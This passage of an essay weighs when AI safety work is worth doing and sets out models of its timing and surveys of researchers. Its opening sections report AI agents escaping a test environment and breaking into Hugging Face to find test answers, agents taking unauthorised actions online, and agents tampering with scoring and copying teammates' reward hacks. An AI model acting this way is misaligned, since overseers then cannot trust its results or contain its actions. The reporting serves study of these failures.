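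The most serious known case also came in July 2026. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Pachocki notes that the agents never tried to manipulate people, a limit they had kept from their training, but they ignored other limits. In August, Chris Stokel-Walker described in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* a British evaluation in which agents using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions online.

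In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gave the models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, repeated each version five times, and counted the runs in which a model tampered with the scoring, defeated the purpose of the task or crossed a boundary. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
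| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these are recent language models, so the low scores at the top of the table show that frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of the design. They also suggest that developers can greatly reduce it, although the tracker cannot show which techniques made the difference. A low average can still hide a weakness, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

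AISI warned that the same rate of cheating could have worse consequences in a more capable model, because it may find cheats that do more harm and are harder to detect. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model that did a million tasks would cheat in 8,000 of them. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the further worry that a model may also cheat when more is at stake. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 that gives this some support. In the study, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

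Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five agents starting independently would cheat is about 86%. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

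Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, to test whether labelling it as rejected would stop other agents from copying it. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents also cheated on a new problem with an empty record. The rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

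Reward hacking has persisted through several changes in how people build AI, and researchers knew what to look for in 2026 partly because of the earlier cases. But they had to test agents that could read one another's work to discover how it spreads and how little a rejection helps. The boat race could not have shown this because it had only one learning program, and a company that tested its agents one at a time could miss it too.

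### Whether the missing car has arrived

According to Pachocki, the best models of late 2026 can operate a computer, work with people and other AI systems, and carry out research projects. He says they are also starting to extend science and becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. These models are general enough for researchers to experiment on, unlike the game-playing programs of 2015, though it is debatable whether they match humans on a wide enough range of tasks to count as AGI.

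This ability came largely from extending known techniques. Pachocki attributes most of the progress to greater computing power and sees the new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. When Littman told Kaufman in July 2017 that prosaic AGI was not possible, researchers had already published the transformer and the method of learning from human preferences. Developers later added much more, especially training models to reason at length, but that training used reinforcement learning, Littman's own field. He was wrong about how far these techniques could go, whether or not they lead to AGI.

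He was right that people would not understand the result. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise. He doubts that anyone will develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

In 2015 researchers had no system to test and no agreed theory of intelligence. They now have systems to test but still lack an agreed theory. If Littman meant that they needed a system, most of his objection no longer applies. If he meant that they needed a theory, his objection implies that safety work is also futile on products that hundreds of millions of people use. Yet OpenAI found and addressed faults in its long-running model without such a theory, and Kouremetis reduced cheating with a few sentences of instructions. A theory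 would help, particularly in predicting what the next model will do, but engineers can make some progress without one.

Researchers can also learn something about the setting from released systems. They now know that agents share files, read one another's work and have access to the internet, so they can design safeguards for those conditions. They still have to guess how people will use a much more capable system.

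### The case for a break

LeCun thinks today's language models are the wrong machines to study. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" must come first. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because the number of possible words is finite. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, so he thinks a system cannot learn how the physical world works by predicting every detail.

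LeCun is working on a design called JEPA, which learns a simplified description of what it observes and makes its predictions within that description. He compares this to the gas law, which lets a physicist predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring where each molecule is. A system with a good model of this kind could predict the effects of different actions and search for a sequence that leads to the desired result. LeCun now runs a company that develops such ideas, and other researchers are also pursuing alternatives to ever larger language models, as the news site Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026).

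If LeCun is right, some current safety work would lose its value. He wants the system to plan in an abstract form instead of in words, so researchers could not check its written reasoning. That safeguard depends on one design, and Pachocki says it is already weakening. Other safety work might become more relevant. A machine that searches for any sequence of actions leading to a specified result is close to the agent that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, and it would knock over the vase unless the specification included the vase.

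Byrnes expects AGI to use something like the cortex's learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that an AI using this algorithm could learn to think at a human level on something like a single gaming computer's graphics chip. Once such a system did anything impressive, he thinks, 30 person-years of research or less would make it superintelligent. A team of 60 could do that much work in six months.

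On this forecast, people would get no chance to learn from the new system in use, because it would seem unimportant until shortly before it became superintelligent and its developers might never release the weaker versions. Byrnes therefore agrees with Littman that present AI cannot stand in for AGI, but he rejects the advice to wait, because once there is an AGI to test, it may be too late to design the safety measures. He thinks researchers can study the brain in the meantime.

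Byrnes writes in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that brain-like AGI would have somewhat more in common with the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go than with language models. So even if his forecast is correct, the early research on reward hacking would still be useful, and the boat race might be a better guide to such an AGI than GPT-6.2 Astra. Byrnes admits that language models are still improving, and recommends that different researchers prepare for different kinds of AGI. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised by how capable and cooperative Anthropic's coding agent had become, but Byrnes still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different.

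In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander treats AI designs as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. On this view, findings about how systems exploit a reward would carry over to anything that learns from rewards, while findings about chatbots' manners might not.

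Continuity could also fail for people outside the AI companies even if it holds inside them. A company can let its own staff use a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. If a company builds three generations of a model between releases, outsiders see three small steps as one large one. Outside researchers would then have to prepare for a system several steps beyond any they had tested, and OpenAI's case for learning through gradual release would no longer apply.

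### Building stronger models in order to study them

AI companies have used a version of Littman's premise to justify their work. They argue that if researchers need the machine to make it safe, somebody concerned about safety has to build it. Anthropic made this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which said that many serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and would be hard to solve without such systems. Pachocki adds that progress on alignment has usually depended on progress in AI generally. But he says the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others.

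The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise that the danger is unavoidable. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that the harms from leading AI companies are side effects of reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence. He thinks the companies could concentrate on useful products and follow ordinary safety procedures in their research. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a related warning that progress is bad if it brings the deadline for solving the problem closer without helping to solve it. They also deny that alignment research has to wait for larger training runs.

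Events in 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI found new faults in its long-running model only because it had built the model. But Kouremetis and Vaid made their discoveries with models that others had already built, and neither needed a stronger one. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. During a slowdown, researchers could still study why GPT-6.2 Astra cheats so much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they would not find the faults that appear only in stronger models.

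## Timing models and researchers' judgements of early safety work

Some faults appear only in stronger models, so part of the work on AGI safety has to wait until those models exist. The value of doing the rest early is harder to judge. Littman called such early work futile, but in 2014 and 2015 two researchers in Oxford tried to estimate its value.

### Ord on waiting and starting

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, about when to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that a different danger or a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream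 AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, the person would have achieved more by working later.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He did not break this figure down, but several moderate losses multiplied together could produce it. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of approaching it in a useful way, and a 50% chance of being work nobody else would have done, and that later tools will halve the time the work takes. The early project is then worth about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) as much as a later one that avoids all four losses.

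Four other effects favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction. The sooner they turn, the less effort they waste.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, such as a degree or political influence. People who gain them early have longer to use them.
- Growth means using work now to get more work later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work.
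- Serial depth means that some tasks have stages that people must finish in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most specific research until later.

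This is close to Littman's split between scoping and safety mechanisms. Course setting includes finding out which dangers are real, as scoping does, and the specific research that Ord wanted to postpone includes designing mechanisms. But Ord, unlike Littman, made an exception for early technical research that people might need to learn whether a risk was credible, or to make the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

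Ord's "less than a tenth" also compares the value of the same work at two dates, but a researcher cannot move a year of work from 2014 to 2040 and can only choose what to do with the year in 2014. Early technical work might be a serious mistake for someone who could recruit and train ten good researchers instead, while even a tenth of the later value is a gain for someone who would otherwise have designed advertising software.

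### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord wrote as though people knew roughly when AGI would arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, examined what happens if they don't. Many people will be able to prepare for an AGI fifty years away, but only those working now can prepare for one that arrives soon.

Cotton-Barratt's model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. For example, suppose making AGI safe could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the answer is equally likely to lie in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 25 points but costs ten times as much. After *x* researcher-years, the chance of success is

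ln(*x*/10) / ln(10,000)

The slope of this curve gives the value of one more researcher-year, which is about 0.11/*x*. Here *x* includes all the work people will do before they need the solution, not just what they have done so far. If that total is 100 researcher-years, one more adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success. If it is 1,000, one more adds only 0.011 points. The value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*x* whenever the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort.

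Cotton-Barratt then compared work aimed at two scenarios. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In L, it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Each scenario has three quantities:

- *p* is the probability of the scenario.
- *n* is the relevance of work done now, compared with work done when AGI is nearly here. It turns Ord's nearsightedness into a number.
- *r* is the total amount of relevant work people will do before AGI arrives.

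An extra unit of work is worth *p* × *n*/*r*. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

In the last fraction L is on top, because the more work a problem will receive, the less each extra unit adds.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work aimed at early AGI is about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late AGI, even though early AGI is less than a quarter as likely.

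The individual estimates ranged from 0.17 to 1.7 for the ratio of probabilities, from 0.5 to 3 for relevance, and from 1.4 to 30 for total work. Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 0.12, and multiplying the three highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the output at face value, and warned that it depends heavily on the assumption about logarithms. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the answer to 1.04, which favours neither kind of work.

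The model also assumes that work done now has no effect on how much people do later. Cotton-Barratt built another version with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Raising the amount done so far by 1% then keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same to the chance of success whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 100,000, so the date of arrival no longer matters. The amount of work needed to add 1% still matters, and it depends on how much people have already done. The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on L as on S, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. In this version, work aimed at late AGI is about one and a half times as valuable.

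Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions and concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value. The growth version does not consider whether the work is relevant. A paper on a useless off switch could still have value in that version if it drew people into the field, so Littman could accept that result without giving up his objection.

### Littman's claim as a number

In these terms, Littman's claim is that *n* is close to zero for safety mechanisms designed before anyone understands AGI. Cotton-Barratt's ratio cannot test this, because it compares two kinds of early work that could both be nearly worthless. If their relevance were 0.0015 and 0.001, the ratio would still be 1.5. Testing the claim requires comparing working now with waiting.

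The same estimates can be used for this. A ratio of 0.22 means that early AGI has an 18% chance and late AGI 82%, if we ignore, as Cotton-Barratt did, the possibility that AGI takes longer still. Suppose a researcher can do a year's work now or in 20 years. Work done now has relevance *n* in either scenario, and postponed work has a relevance of 1 but comes too late if AGI arrives early. An extra year is worth ten times as much in the early scenario, because people will have done a tenth as much work. Counting a fully relevant year in the late scenario as 1, the two choices are worth:

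- Working now: 0.18 × 10*n* + 0.82*n* = 2.62*n*
- Waiting: 0.82

| Relevance of work done now (*n*) | Value of working now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

The two choices are equal when *n* is about 0.31. At Ord's figure of 0.1, waiting is three times as good, which supports Littman's practical advice. Early work still has some value at that figure, and it becomes futile only when *n* is practically zero.

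The break-even point depends heavily on the forecast. If early and late AGI are equally likely, working now is worth 5.5*n* and waiting is worth 0.5, so work with a tenth of full relevance is just worth starting. If early AGI has only a 2% chance, which is nearer to what Littman believed in 2011, *n* has to exceed 0.83. Two people can therefore agree about how much relevance early work will keep and still disagree about whether to start it.

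No single value of *n* fits all safety research. When designs change, a test for whether an AI system deceives its users may stay largely relevant, while an off switch for one kind of program may become irrelevant. Researchers applied learning from people's choices to video games in 2017 and to GPT-3 five years later, so its relevance in 2017 was well above zero, but few people could have picked it out in advance.

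High stakes are a reason to care about the problem, but they don't favour early technical work over other ways of addressing it. They can make such work look worthwhile even when *n* is very small. With 1,000 researcher-years and the range of difficulty used above, an extra year with a relevance of 0.01 raises the chance of success by about one in a million. If failure would kill eight billion people, that year saves nearly 9,000 lives on average. But the same calculation favours almost any attempt to prevent extinction, however unlikely to succeed, including other things the researcher could do with the year.

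### Planning when the date is uncertain

In *Broad Timelines*, written twelve years after his first essay, Ord argued that nobody should plan around a single date for AGI. In March 2026, he forecast the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median date was 2038, but his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord thinks people cannot wait for this uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until AGI is very close, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He also thinks direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

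Ord also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he saw a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If AGI is further off, nearsightedness becomes a problem again in a different form. Ord points out that transformers did not exist nine years before he wrote, and he advises people planning for a late arrival to be less keen on work tailored to the details of today's world.

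Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note labelled as rough, compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. With the early date, fewer people would work on the problem and the risk of AI taking control would be greater. Later dates give people time to understand the problem and increase their resources. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3.

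Forethought concludes that people who can do technical or policy work immediately probably have the most influence over AI takeover if AI arrives early, while funders have more if it arrives later, because large sums take time to spend well. Cotton-Barratt's two models similarly favour direct work for early AGI and growth for late AGI. None of these analyses settles how relevant the direct work will be, which is what Littman disputes.

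### Leaving the work to later AI systems

Waiting looks more attractive if future AI can do the research. Karnofsky expected in 2012 that people would use specialised AI to think about AGI, and AI companies are now trying something similar. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

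People had already described all ten failures and learned to measure them. An agent can try many remedies for such a failure and keep whichever scores best. Someone still has to notice the failure, build the test, and check that a better score means better behaviour. If AI will later find the remedies, early work on tests therefore becomes more valuable, while early work on remedies may lose most of its value.

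Choosing what to study is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60% of the time (about 55 pairs), compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match or beat the model's score about 4% of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Astra scored below chance and two other models scored near it, so the newer models were no better at judging proposals.

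Littman complained in 2017 that nobody could tell whether work on AGI safety was progress. The TASTE results suggest that people can tell good proposals from bad ones better than chance, at least by the standards of other experts. But if experts agree with one another only about three times in four when choosing between two proposals, they will often be wrong about which early work will prove useful. Nobody yet knows whether the proposals they prefer turn out to work.

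In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on Windows on Theory in January 2025, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argued against relying on a future AI scientist to do safety research. The plan requires AI to be capable of expert safety research some time before powerful AI is widely used. Barak expects no such gap, because AI improves unevenly and many competing companies release it as they develop it. He thinks people will already depend on AI in dangerous settings by the time it is superhuman at safety research.

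Barak also doubts that a clever enough researcher could solve safety with a single idea. He expects it to need many layers of defence, some of which people have to build beforehand. An AI that finds flaws in software is much less useful if the affected machines have no secure way to receive updates. Even known remedies spread slowly. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 as late as 2020. Windows on Theory recommends reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety work throughout, instead of saving that work for later.

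In Cotton-Barratt's model, early safety work could lose much of its value if AI later does most of the research. Suppose people will do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and AI will add another 99,000 if it arrives in time and people can trust it. If AI does add them, an extra year of human work is worth a hundredth of what it would be otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that the AI researchers come too late or prove untrustworthy, the extra year's expected value is 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 21%, of the original, and nearly all of that comes from the cases where AI doesn't do the work. Someone who expects AI to do most of the research should therefore choose early work that would still help if it doesn't.

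### What AI researchers told interviewers

Alexander Kruel questioned many researchers, including Littman, about AI risk in a series that began in 2011. Their answers differed widely. Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, while Littman thought the public already worried too much. The series includes only researchers who chose to reply, so it shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

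Scott Alexander reviewed the opinions of prominent AI researchers in 2015. Krakovna (2015) reported in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that there was support for starting early on preliminary parts of the problem. Alexander had picked these researchers for their prestige, and Jeff Kaufman later got a different impression of the field. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), written shortly before he talked to Littman, Kaufman guessed that most machine-learning researchers thought AGI was too far away for anyone to know what it would be like or make progress now.

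Vael Gates came closer to a representative sample. *Interviews* reports that Gates talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Three-quarters said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build AI general enough to do all current human jobs. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years, though some gave more than one answer.

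The interviewees disagreed about whether such systems would dangerously fail to do what their designers intended. Some who doubted it thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or would catch it in testing. Four researchers who talked to AI Impacts also expected people to solve AI safety by default. The Alignment Newsletter, whose author was one of the four, noted that they all thought sudden jumps in AI were relatively unlikely. Their optimism about leaving problems until later therefore relies on the same forecast as Littman's.

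The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* completely agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers meant, and that this was dangerous. But the neuroscientist expected general AI to take at least 50 years and described work on the danger as "something to get to eventually". The neuroscientist gave other interests and the lack of urgency as reasons for not working on it, and did not claim that early work was bound to fail.

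Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 showed some interest. Gates belonged to the alignment community and tended to ask this of people who seemed receptive, so the share of all the researchers who were interested was probably lower. Other researchers said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Developers have since found many, so some of those researchers might answer differently now. Opinions also changed easily. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

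### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked much larger groups a question close to the one Littman raised. It first summarises Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out a request to the letter, even where the result is not what people wanted. It then asks how valuable it is to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI. In 2016, according to Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog, the answers were:

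| Value of working on the problem now | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Much less than other problems | 22% |
| Less | 41% |
| The same | 28% |
| More | 7% |
| Much more | 1.4% |

Alexander took this to mean that many researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. AI Impacts instead emphasised that a third thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. Neither reading shows that most researchers agreed with Littman. Those who thought the work futile would presumably have chosen "much less", but only 22% did, and some of them may have thought the problem unreal rather than too early to solve.

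In a 2022 survey, 27% of respondents thought the problem more valuable or much more valuable to work on than other problems, up from about 8%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes that survey and a larger one from October 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%, and the 2023 survey had 2,778, a rate of 15%. All respondents had recently published at leading AI venues.

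In 2023, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Safety research as a whole had more support. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. That question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, such as making algorithms easier to interpret. Littman helped to fund safety research on existing learning systems, so he could have favored giving such research higher priority and still kept his objection.

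Only about one in seven of the people invited responded in 2023, so the results could be skewed if those worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation. They found no sign of a large bias, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

Other critics objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the survey, later regretted participating.

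The wording of a survey question can affect how worried researchers appear to be. In a University College London survey, which Ananya Karanam reported on in autumn 2025, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. About 3% named a threat to human existence, 4% named alignment or control, and 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening.

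None of these surveys asked whether a safety mechanism designed today would work on AGI. When researchers call alignment less valuable to work on, they might mean that AGI is distant, that the danger is exaggerated, that enough people are already working on it, or that nobody knows how to begin. Only the last is Littman's reason. A larger sample would measure these opinions more precisely but would not add evidence about *n*, because most respondents have never tried to apply a safety method from one generation of AI to the next.

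Researchers' views on timing also depend on forecasts, which change with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey, respondents asked to give a year for each of several probabilities put a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey just over a year before.

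Forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics have already been tested. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median of its 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, about 24 years before the date implied by the 2023 survey. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check each step of a proof. But researchers who recommended waiting because AGI was decades away were relying on the same kind of forecast.
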